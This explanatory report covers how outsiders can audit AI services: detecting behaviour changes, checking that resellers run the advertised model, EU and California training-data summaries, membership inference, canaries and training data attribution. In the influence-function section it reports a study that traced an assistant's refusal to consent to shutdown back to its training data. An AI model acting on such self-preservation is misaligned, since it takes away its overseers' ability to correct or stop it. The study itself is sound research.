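Providers can make testing more expensive without intending to hide anything. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when people used them through OpenRouter, so anyone running a test that needs only one token had to pay for 16.

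### Testing a chat app

Most of these methods don't work on an app such as ChatGPT. Users generally can't set the temperature to zero or see probabilities, so random sampling hides small changes. Memory and routing add further variation. Hidden reasoning also prevented researchers from using B3IT on two endpoints, because its software could not observe the model's first word.

Asking the assistant which model it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models often named their family or developer, but correctly stated their size or degree of quantization less than 5% of the time. A system prompt could also make models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba identify themselves as Meta's Llama.

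A user can still look for larger changes in behaviour that she cares about:

1. Choose a few prompts with a clear pass or fail, such as "Answer in one sentence".
2. Run each one about twenty times in separate chats with memory off, and save the replies with the date, the model's label and the settings.
3. Repeat the same test when the assistant seems different, and compare the pass rates.
4. Look for a matching date in the release notes and in any published system prompts.

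If the assistant followed an instruction 90% of the time before a change and 50% afterwards, twenty replies from each period will usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a fall of a few percentage points could take hundreds. The user also has to start collecting replies before the change, because she probably won't be able to test the old version later.

### Checking that the model is the one advertised

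Some tests address the more serious suspicion that a company is selling access to one model and running another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often to people in countries where the official API isn't available. The study found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. If a service ran a different model from the one it sold, the published results could be wrong.

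LLMmap identifies a model by sending it a fixed set of questions and finding the known model whose answers are most similar. Researchers used it to test 24 endpoints, covering eight models on each of three services. For 11 of them, the best match was not the model the service claimed to offer. On two services, the model offered as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

The researchers checked the method on six endpoints they set up themselves, three of them honest. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model equality testing was less reliable, with rates of about 5% and 19%. If all 24 commercial endpoints had been honest, a 3% error rate would have produced fewer than one false positive on average, so LLMmap's errors are unlikely to explain all 11.

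Individual results are still hard to interpret. Two of the mismatches pointed to a larger model than the one advertised, with "GPT-4o-mini" looking like GPT-4o and "GPT-5-mini" looking like GPT-5. Such a swap would be unlikely to save a reseller money. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model, yet their accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for the official API. The services may have run the genuine model with different settings, but the tests couldn't establish that.

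An honest provider can also fail such a test. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a genuine copy of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, in nine configurations that a coding service might reasonably use, and applied six existing tests. When they switched off the model's reasoning, three of the tests, including model equality testing, misidentified it as a different model every time. Another test made the same mistake in 67.5% of its checks when reasoning was on.

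Collecting more data makes this problem worse. The service really does differ from the one reference configuration the tests compare it with, so a larger sample makes the difference clearer. The error is treating every difference as a change of model.

Ignoring small differences doesn't solve the problem either. Some legitimate configuration changes altered the coding assistant's behaviour more than real substitutions, such as replacing the model with a 4-bit version. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging any honest service would miss those substitutions.

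Lu and colleagues' own method, CertClaim, starts with a list of configurations the provider may use and collects examples of the genuine model in each one. It rejects the provider's claim only if no listed configuration can explain all the evidence. CertClaim kept false accusations within its intended limit in all 18 experimental settings, with an average ROC AUC of 0.992. It was weaker at detecting substitutes that blended the claimed model's weights with those of a closely related model. The guarantee against false accusations covers only the listed configurations, so an honest provider that used an unlisted system prompt could still fail the test.

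Whether an alarm of this kind is false depends on what the tester wants to know. A programmer whose assistant has started making more mistakes would find it useful to learn that the provider had switched off its reasoning. But she would have to rule out that explanation before accusing the provider of fraud.

### Help from providers

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose a more direct way for a provider to prove which model it runs. Each model gets a secret list of words to favour in the short reasoning summaries that users see. An auditor who knows the list can count those words to check whether the summary fits the model the provider claims to be using. But if the provider generates the summary separately from the answer, a genuine summary doesn't prove that the same model wrote the answer.

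Stronger proof could come from special hardware that certifies what software it is running, or from cryptography. Both need the provider's cooperation, and cryptographic proofs have been slow. Chauvin and colleagues cite a method that took several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

Some providers' terms may discourage even ordinary testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that Cohere's terms explicitly restrict benchmarking, while those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict competing uses in language that could cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause, and according to press reports, benchmarking was among its concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would treat an academic auditor the same way, but an auditor might not want to take the risk.

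Abraham and Bucknall want the law to protect good-faith testing for research and public oversight. They also propose that providers disclose changes to system prompts, filters and routing within a fixed period, and repeat their safety evaluations if a model's abilities or refusals change by more than a set amount. A provider could tune its system to pass a known set of test prompts while its behaviour on other prompts changed, so they suggest changing the test prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some secret.

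## Checking what a developer says about its training data

Testing a model's replies can show that it has changed, but seldom what data the developer used to change it. A user who wants to know whether conversations like hers were used to train a new model has to start with what the developer publishes. The European Union and California now require developers to publish some information about their training data. Outsiders can test a few of these statements statistically and could check many more if developers cooperated.

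### The European template

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained it on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form they must fill in. The form covers data from every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, but not documents that a model only retrieves while answering.

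The form requires more detail about some sources than others. A developer must name each public data set that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used for a given type of content, such as text or images. If it collected web pages itself, it must list the 10% of domain names that supplied the most content. For licensed data, it only has to state that it has licensing agreements and what types of content they cover. It gives the total amount of data by choosing one of three broad ranges, and the highest range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens.

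The developer answers two yes-or-no questions about users, one on whether it trained on people's interactions with the model and one on whether it trained on data from its other products. If it answers yes to the second, it must describe those products in general terms and tick the types of content. It doesn't have to disclose how many conversations it used, when people wrote them or what share of the training data they made up.

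The rule has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. On August 2, 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce the rule. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but it will not investigate whether the company trained on a particular work.

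### How companies have complied

For most of the first year, the largest developers published no summaries. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported that OpenAI and Google had released only brief descriptions of their data alongside new models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The search did find four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4.

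They scored these five documents on up to 242 points, divided between transparency (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people could find and understand it). The summary for Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

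The approach of enforcement probably helped get summaries published. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) July 29, four days before the AI Office's new powers began. In early August, the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). A later count on the Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, and 46 models that had none but needed one in the Lab's view. OpenAI, for example, had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the Lab acknowledges that Sol might not need a separate one if OpenAI built it from Luna.

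The August summaries mostly earned a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. According to the AI Accountability Lab, no company had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most companies named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which dated version they had used. Without the version, a website owner can't look up whether her pages were in it.

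These grades partly reflect the Lab's own choices. It gives more weight to the questions it considers important, and it treats optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that fill them in. A company can therefore get a mediocre grade without breaking the law. The Lab also sees only the documents, not the training data, so a good grade doesn't establish that the answers are true.

### What one summary reveals about conversations

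In the user data section of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answers "No" when asked whether it trained the model on users' interactions with that model, and "Yes" when asked whether it used data from its other products, which it describes as "products such as ChatGPT, and Codex". The answers probably differ because the document predates the model's release by a day, so any ChatGPT conversations OpenAI had collected from the public were with earlier models. A user who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained the model on people's chats.

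| What a user might ask | What OpenAI discloses |
|---|---|
| Did OpenAI train this model on people's conversations? | Yes, subject to privacy settings, opt-outs and its policies |
| Only on text? | No, also on images, video and audio |
| How recent are the conversations? | It collected some of the training data as late as August 6, 2026, but gives no separate date for conversations |
| How many did it use? | Nothing |
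| Did the model learn to imitate them, or did OpenAI use them to score replies? | Nothing |
| Did OpenAI remove personal details first? | It uses filters to "reduce" personal information, with no figure for how much they miss |
| Did it use mine? | Nothing about individual accounts |

The summary is more specific than a privacy policy. OpenAI's policy allows it to train on chats, while in the summary the company confirms that it trained this model on user data. Maynard, who compared several summaries on a personal blog, found that Meta also answered yes about user data, while the developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 answered no.

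User conversations could also have influenced GPT-6 Astra indirectly. OpenAI generated some of the model's training data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. If those models had learned something from users, GPT-6 Astra could have learned it from the text they generated, even if OpenAI included none of the original chats.

### California's law and the transparency index

California requires less disclosure under AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), developers of generative AI systems for public use in the state must publish "high-level" information about their training data, but the law doesn't define that term. The law covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 (CADE, *California implements training data transparency rules for generative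 AI systems*). The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that AB 2013 may also cover companies that materially modify someone else's model.

The law sets no specific penalty for companies that ignore it, according to another law firm, Davis+Gilbert. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published documents anyway. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's filings as general, without details of particular data sets. xAI sued the state instead. AI CERTS, which sells AI certifications, reports in *California’s Data Transparency Law* that a federal judge refused to block enforcement.

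Researchers also compare what companies disclose voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But new entrants don't explain why Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025 among the six companies in all three editions, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14 in 2025, while IBM scored 95, so a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do.

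Training data was among the areas companies disclosed least about. A company can get full marks even for a general statement. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave Anthropic the point for its data acquisition methods because it listed its sources for Claude 4, including data from users who had opted in. The list didn't include amounts, and the index doesn't test whether such statements are accurate.

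### Inferring training data from a model's behaviour

An outsider who doubts a company's statement can look for signs of the data in the model. Training on a text usually lowers the model's loss on it, which is the average of −log p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. But almost any model has a low loss on a standard legal disclaimer, because so many documents contain similar words. Membership inference therefore compares the loss with what it would have been if the developer had not trained on the text.

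Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers through services from Google and Amazon and found that these models could reveal which records were in their training data. One of the data sets held hospital discharge records, where simply being included can be sensitive.

A strong version of the test uses reference models. The tester trains many models similar to the one in question, some with the text and some without, and records the loss of each on that text. The tester then computes

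p(observed loss | trained with the text) / p(observed loss | trained without it)

Suppose the reference models' losses average 2.2 for those trained on the text and 2.4 for those trained without it, and both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the model under test has a loss of 2.1, the likelihood ratio is e⁴, so that loss is about 55 times as likely if the developer trained on the text as if it didn't. A loss of 2.3 gives a ratio of 1, which favours neither explanation.

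Membership inference attacks, which test whether a given text was in a model's training data, work poorly on large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried a range of these tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The models had been trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so the researchers knew which texts were included. In most settings the tests did barely better than guessing. One reason is that training uses an enormous number of texts only a few times each, so no single text has much effect. Another is that a text left out of the training data, such as a news report, may share most of its sentences with one that was included.

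Many earlier tests did not use reference models, which take a lot of compute to train, so it was unclear whether a stronger test would succeed. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) reports a test with reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. The models had up to a billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading assistants. The test could distinguish texts in the training data from others, but in practical settings its ROC AUC stayed below 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5).

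The share of trained texts that a test detects at a low false-positive rate is more useful than its AUC to someone who wants to accuse a company. If the scores for trained and untrained texts followed normal distributions with the same spread, which real scores may not, a test with an AUC of 0.7 would detect about 6% of the trained texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and only about 1% of them at a rate of 0.1%. If an auditor ran this test at the 1% rate on 10,000 conversations, of which the company had used 100, it would correctly flag about six and wrongly flag about 99.

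Testing many texts together can give stronger evidence than testing one. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on language models only when the tester has several documents. Under the same assumptions, a test with an AUC of 0.55 on one paragraph would reach about 0.90 on 100 independent paragraphs, if the company had used either all of them or none. Publishers with large archives therefore have a better chance of detecting that their text was used than a user with one private chat. But pooling also adds up any other consistent difference between the suspected texts and the comparison texts, such as their dates or subjects, which can be mistaken for evidence of training.

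### Why a high score isn't proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this problem goes deeper than weak tests. Convincing a judge requires showing that the test would rarely accuse a company that had not used the data. If x is the disputed text and D is everything else in the training set, the false-positive rate is

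P[the test accuses the model | the developer trained it on D without x]

Measuring this would require training the model repeatedly without the text. Outsiders don't know what else was in the training set or exactly how the company trained the model, and they couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

Testing thousands of other texts doesn't show how often the test would give a false alarm on the text in dispute. In an example from the paper, chance events in training give a model a low loss on the disputed text half the time, even when it wasn't trained on that text, and a high loss on every other text it never saw. A tester who tried those other texts would find no false alarms, yet the test would wrongly flag the disputed text half the time.

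Researchers have proposed several substitutes for the missing model, and Zhang and colleagues find a fault in each. The most common is to compare the disputed text with similar texts from after the model's cutoff date, the date of its latest training data. A later news article may mention people and events absent from the training data, so the model's loss on it would probably be higher than on the disputed article, even if the developer had trained on neither.

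Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff removes much of that difference. One study did this with research papers from either side of February 2023, the cutoff for the OpenLLaMA model. The results can only support claims about texts from around that month. The developer might also have collected its papers a year earlier. The training data would then include none of the papers in the test, even if it included thousands of older ones.

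Another proposal is for an author to compare a model's loss on a published text with its loss on drafts she kept private. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne, and suppose a developer removed every excerpt of her books from its training data. The model would still have a lower loss on the text with "Harry Potter" than on the version with "Leo Osborne", because it had learned the name from reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the developer had trained on the books.

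The argument doesn't depend on which signal a test uses. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) later used overlapping phrases, and *G-Drift MIA* (2026) used shifts in a model's internal features. However sensitive a test is, an outsider still needs to know how often it would give a positive result for a company that hadn't trained on the text. But the argument is about outsiders trying to prove that existing texts were used, and membership inference has other uses. A developer that knows its own training set can measure the error rate, for example when it checks whether a model has memorised private data. An inconclusive test might also justify asking a court for the company's records, which would be better evidence.

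Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. The first is extraction, in which a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long, distinctive passage, say of 50 tokens, that it would be very unlikely to produce by chance. The second is watermarking, in which the owner subtly rewrites the text before publishing it, using software that favours a secret set of words, then tests whether the model favours them too. They cite research that detected a watermark when it was in as little as 5% of the training text. If a model trained on ten trillion tokens needed the same share, the owner would have to watermark 500 billion tokens, far more than any individual could produce. The third kind uses canaries and needs much less text.

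### The random canary

A canary planted in an assistant's memory can show what the assistant stored about a user. To test training, the owner of a website or document can use one like this:

1. Make a list of 1,000 random strings of the same form.
2. Draw one at random, put it in the text and keep the others secret.
3. When the new model comes out, compute its loss on all 1,000 strings and put them in order.

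If the developer did not train on the published string, that string is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss, so the probability that it does is 1 in 1,000. In general, with N strings, the probability that the published one is among the k lowest is at most k/N. The tester doesn't need to know what else was in the training data or train a second model, because the probability comes from her own random draw.

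The draw must be random, and the published string must not influence other texts. A code hidden in a web page's formatting meets the second condition because hardly anyone will read it or write about it, whereas an invented name in a popular story might spread. The tester should also give the chosen string to someone else beforehand, so that nobody can accuse her of choosing it after seeing the results. She must count every test she runs, because if she tried the same procedure on 50 unrelated models, there would be about a 5% chance of a chosen string ranking first at least once by luck.

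A poor rank proves much less than a good one, because the developer's filters may have removed a meaningless code but kept the rest of the page, or the model may have seen the code too few times for it to have a measurable effect. To compute the loss, a tester also needs the probability the model assigns to text the tester supplies, which chat apps don't provide.

### Proof with the developer's cooperation

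A developer that wanted people to believe its account of its training data could let others check the training process. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) use the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that convinces a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights.

In one approach, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints, and records which examples it used between one checkpoint and the next. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training on the listed examples and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues also have the developer commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. This makes it harder for the developer to search afterwards for choices that would make a false record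 look right.

Repeating every interval would mean repeating the whole training run, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out, so a verifier would have to check a sample. Suppose there are 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 50 of them at random, using about 5% of the original computation. If the developer used undisclosed data in ten intervals, the verifier has about a 40% chance of checking at least one of them. If the developer used it in only one, the chance is 5%. Even when the developer has been honest, rounding prevents the repetition from matching exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a developer might hide a little extra data within that tolerance.

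Choi and colleagues' other method takes less computation because the verifier only runs the checkpoints, without retraining them. A model temporarily overfits to examples it has just seen, so its loss on them should dip at the next checkpoint and then partly recover. If a supposed training example shows no dip, the developer may not have used it. An auditor could also look for dips on conversations that the developer was supposed to exclude. This should be more sensitive than testing only the finished model, in which the effect has had time to fade. In their experiments, the procedures caught every attack known from earlier work on such proofs, though a developer could invent new ones. The verifier also needs the intermediate weights, which companies keep secret.

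A developer could use cryptography to prove what data it trained a model on without revealing the data or the weights. It would publish a hash of the data, then give a verifier a mathematical proof that running a stated training program on that data produced the model. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) called research on such proofs "nascent" and noted that developers usually made general claims that nobody could verify.

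The main obstacle is computation, since even proving which model wrote a single reply can take minutes. If, for illustration, a proof covered 2,000 tokens of training and took ten minutes, proving a run on ten trillion tokens would take one machine about 95,000 years. Many machines could share the work, but each training step requires more calculation than running the model.

Some processors have secure hardware that can run a program in a protected area and sign a record of which program and data it used. This adds far less computation than a cryptographic proof, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody with physical access has tampered with the machine.

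Even a perfect proof of this kind could show only that a company trained on a certain list of conversations and no others, not that the users had allowed it. To verify their permission, an auditor would have to match the conversations to accounts and check each account's settings on the relevant dates.

### Testing a training switch from outside

In principle, an outsider could adapt the random canary to test whether a company's software obeys its training switch:

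1. Open 200 accounts and turn training off in a randomly chosen half.
2. Invent a village for each account and draw the month of its annual festival at random from ten months. Mention the festival in several ordinary conversations.
3. Avoid rating replies, which can override the switch.
4. Wait for a model whose training data includes that period, then ask it about each village from new accounts with no memories.

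A model that learned nothing would name the right month for about 10 of the 100 villages in each group, even if it favoured certain months, because the tester drew the answers at random. Such a model would have about a 0.2% chance of getting 20 or more right in a given group. A score that high for the accounts with training off would be good evidence that something had gone wrong, but it would not show whether the switch had failed or another exception had let the conversations through.

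The accounts with training on are just as important. If the model named 30 months correctly for that group and 10 for the other, the switch would appear to have worked. The most likely result is about 10 for both, which would be inconclusive because the company might not have selected any of the conversations, or the model might have learned too little from them. A few mentions of a village are a tiny part of the training data, and filters that remove names could delete even those. Repeating the fact hundreds of times would strengthen the signal but make the accounts look less like ordinary users' accounts.

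If the company cooperated, an auditor could instead search the training set for the villages. This would find them even if they had no measurable effect on the weights. A proof of training data could then show that the auditor had searched everything the company trained on.

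## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data

Training data attribution tries to estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. Even if an auditor finds a user's correction to a date about her town's museum in a company's training set, and the new model gives the corrected date, the model may have learned it from the museum's website or other pages.

Researchers usually treat this as a question about what would have happened otherwise: how would the output differ if the developer had left the example out? Let D be the training set, z the example and T the training process. Let f be a measurement of the model, such as the log probability it gives "1931" after a question about the museum. The effect of z is

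f(T(D)) − f(T(D without z))

The direct way to measure how a training example affects a model's behaviour is to train a second model without that example and compare the two. If one training run took a month, testing 1,000 examples one after another would take about 83 years. The random choices in training would also make the comparison noisy.

The definition can also miss the effect of a group of examples. If the website and the user's correction could each have taught the model the date, leaving out only one of them changes almost nothing, so both get a score near zero. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem among the reasons researchers increasingly question the definition.

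### The influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of an example without retraining. The technique comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to modern machine learning. It works out how the trained weights would respond if one example counted very slightly more or less, then extrapolates to removing the example altogether:

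1. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over n examples. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss (the list of its slopes, one for each weight) is zero.
2. Now let example z count slightly more, by an amount ε. If its own loss has gradient g, the total gradient at the old minimum becomes εg, so the minimum must have moved.
3. If the weights move by a small amount Δ, the gradient of the average loss changes by about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of how each slope changes as each weight changes. The new minimum is where HΔ + εg = 0, which gives Δ = −εH⁻¹g.
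4. The measurement f changes by its own gradient, ∇f, multiplied by Δ:

change in f ≈ −ε ∇f · H⁻¹g

Each example makes up 1/n of the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n.

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 provides a simple test of the formula. The mean is the number θ that minimises the average of ½(x − θ)², so finding it is like training a model with a single weight. Here θ = 4, and the gradient of the loss for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The Hessian is 1, and since f is θ itself, its gradient is also 1. Removing the 10 means setting ε = −¼, so the estimated change is ¼ × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.5. This gives a predicted mean of 2.5, compared with the true value of 2.

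The error arises because the formula uses the Hessian for all four numbers. Removing the 10 leaves three quarters of that curvature, so the correct change is −1.5 divided by ¾, or −2. With 1,000 numbers, the error would be only 0.1% of the change.

Koh and Liang checked the formula on a simple model that recognised handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. A training image's influence also differed from its resemblance to the test image. In a model that told 1s from 7s, one training image of a 7 made the model less confident that a test image was a 7, because the two 7s were very different inputs.

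### Applying it to language models

Digit recognition of this kind has a single best set of weights, which training can find. A large network has many sets of weights that fit the data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum. As a result, the Hessian may have no inverse. It also has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights.

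In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) nevertheless applied the method to models up to that size. Their approximation, EK-FAC, treats the layers of the network as independent and replaces each layer's table with a few much smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from a trillion to three million. They also add a small constant to the curvature so that the inverse always exists.

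With these changes, the method now estimates how the finished model would change if it were nudged to fit the example better, with a penalty for moving far from its current weights and predictions. An example that changed the course of the model's learning early in training could therefore get too low a score.

The software must also compute the gradient of every training passage it evaluates. Doing this for the whole pretraining collection would take as much computation as pretraining, and a simple search would have to repeat it for every output. Grosse and colleagues used two shortcuts. One kept only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the output, which could exclude passages related only in meaning. The other compressed the gradients of many outputs so that a single pass through a sample of the data could cover all of those outputs.

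One output that Grosse and colleagues studied was an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the training passages that most influenced the refusal shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its subject. In the largest model, the most influential passages included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and a story about a man struggling to survive in the desert. They concluded that such role-playing came mainly from imitating similar behaviour in the training data.

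Influence was usually spread over many passages, so naming a single "source" for a reply would often be misleading. Passages also had little influence unless the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. A web page that began "In 1931, the town opened its museum" might therefore do little to help the model answer a question about when the museum opened.

The calculations covered only pretraining, although the refusal came from a fine-tuned assistant. This is a serious limitation for someone interested in her own conversations, because companies often use conversations in fine-tuning.

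### Scoring predictions against retraining

To find out whether an attribution method is right, researchers have to retrain some models after all. The usual test, the linear datamodeling score, works as follows:

1. Remove a random 1% of the training data, retrain the model and record its loss on a chosen test example.
2. Have the attribution method predict that loss.
3. Repeat this with many different random subsets.
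4. Rank the retrained models by predicted loss and by actual loss, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

A score of 1 means the method put the models in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means its order was no better than chance. If a method ranked four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and the true order was 1, 3, 2, 4, its score would be 0.8. The score depends only on the order of the predictions, not their size, so a method that predicted every effect as ten times too large could still score 1.

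*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) used this test to compare its own method with EK-FAC and TRAK. TRAK, which dates from 2023, computes gradients for every training example, often from several copies of the model, and uses random projection to shrink them to a manageable size. On a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the older methods about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights that the researchers fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the older methods did no better than random guessing.

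Training is a long series of small updates, each of which depends on the one before. MAGIC starts from the final measurement and works backwards through these updates, without using the Hessian. At each update, it calculates how the measurement would change if each example had counted slightly more. It then adds up each example's contributions across all the updates. The calculation builds on *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which made it practical for models with up to two billion weights.

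The comparison somewhat favoured MAGIC because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed every random choice in training. MAGIC predicts how that particular run would have turned out if the data had been different, whereas the older methods predict the average over many runs. MAGIC works only if small changes to the data have smooth effects on training, which can require adjusting the training procedure. Its accuracy falls as researchers remove more data.

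The greater problem is that tracing one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the whole calculation must be repeated for the next output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPELL, a method that reduces the number of backward passes by measuring combinations of outputs and estimating the individual results from them. SPELL needs much less computation for large numbers of outputs but loses much of the accuracy. The table gives scores for 500 outputs after removing 1% of the data. The language model had 92 million weights, and the attribution covered only its fine-tuning on 2,048 passages from simple stories.

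| Method | Backward passes through training | Score, image classifier | Score, small language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start from a model's output. They briefly train the model to make that output more likely, and separately to make it less likely, then measure which training examples it becomes better or worse at predicting. They reason that if learning the output helps the model predict an example, learning the example probably helped it produce the output. They report better results than earlier methods on measures of influence.

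### Whether the top results are relevant

A person investigating one reply would probably look at the ten highest-ranked training examples instead of predicting the effect of removing a random 1%. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether such lists contain the relevant examples. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that displayed a certain grammatical pattern or mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They chose questions that only the model with the full data got right, and counted how many of the top ten results were sentences withheld from the other model.

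For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top results were direct examples of the pattern. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the share was at most 30% in the largest model. For facts, it was at most 35% with one collection of text and 26% with Wikipedia.

Some of the other results were still useful evidence. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top results for facts mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. These results aren't necessarily mistakes, because a model can get a fact right partly because the answer appeared often in its training data. But someone expecting a source that states the fact would usually be disappointed.

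Removing training data can also have effects that are hard to guess. When the researchers removed sentences about Warsaw, a model that had got the capital of the Czech Republic wrong could now answer Prague, because Warsaw was no longer a strong competing answer.

The tests used small models, with one training run for each condition, so the exact percentages may not apply to current assistants. The ranking of examples also relied on comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one. An investigator with a single reply has no such pair, and without one the ranking was much less useful for two of the four grammatical patterns.

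Different methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. In a dispute over payment, for example, a publisher could report results from the method that ranked its articles highest, and the developer from the one that ranked them lowest. Agreeing on the method before seeing any results would prevent this, though the agreed method could still be wrong.

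### Searching for the same words

It is much easier to find where the words of a reply occur in the training data. The Allen Institute for AI built a tool for this, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe as tracing outputs back to trillions of training tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out its main steps:

1. Split the reply into tokens.
2. Starting from each new word, find the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data.
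3. Adjust the ends so that no match cuts a word in half.
4. Discard any match that lies inside a longer one.

The tool then retrieves and ranks documents that contain the matches. In an example about the singer Celine Dion, one matched phrase is "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the software looks at the middle of the index, decides which half would contain the phrase, and repeats the process on that half. Searching four trillion tokens this way takes about 42 steps.

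Users can read the matching documents and judge them for themselves, which they can't do with an influence score. A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that they caused the reply. Hundreds of other biographies may contain the same phrase, and the model might have written it even if none of them had been in the training data. The tool can also miss a real source. If a page says that the museum opened five years after the town hall, and the town hall opened in 1926, a model might learn the date 1931 from that page even though the page never mentions it.

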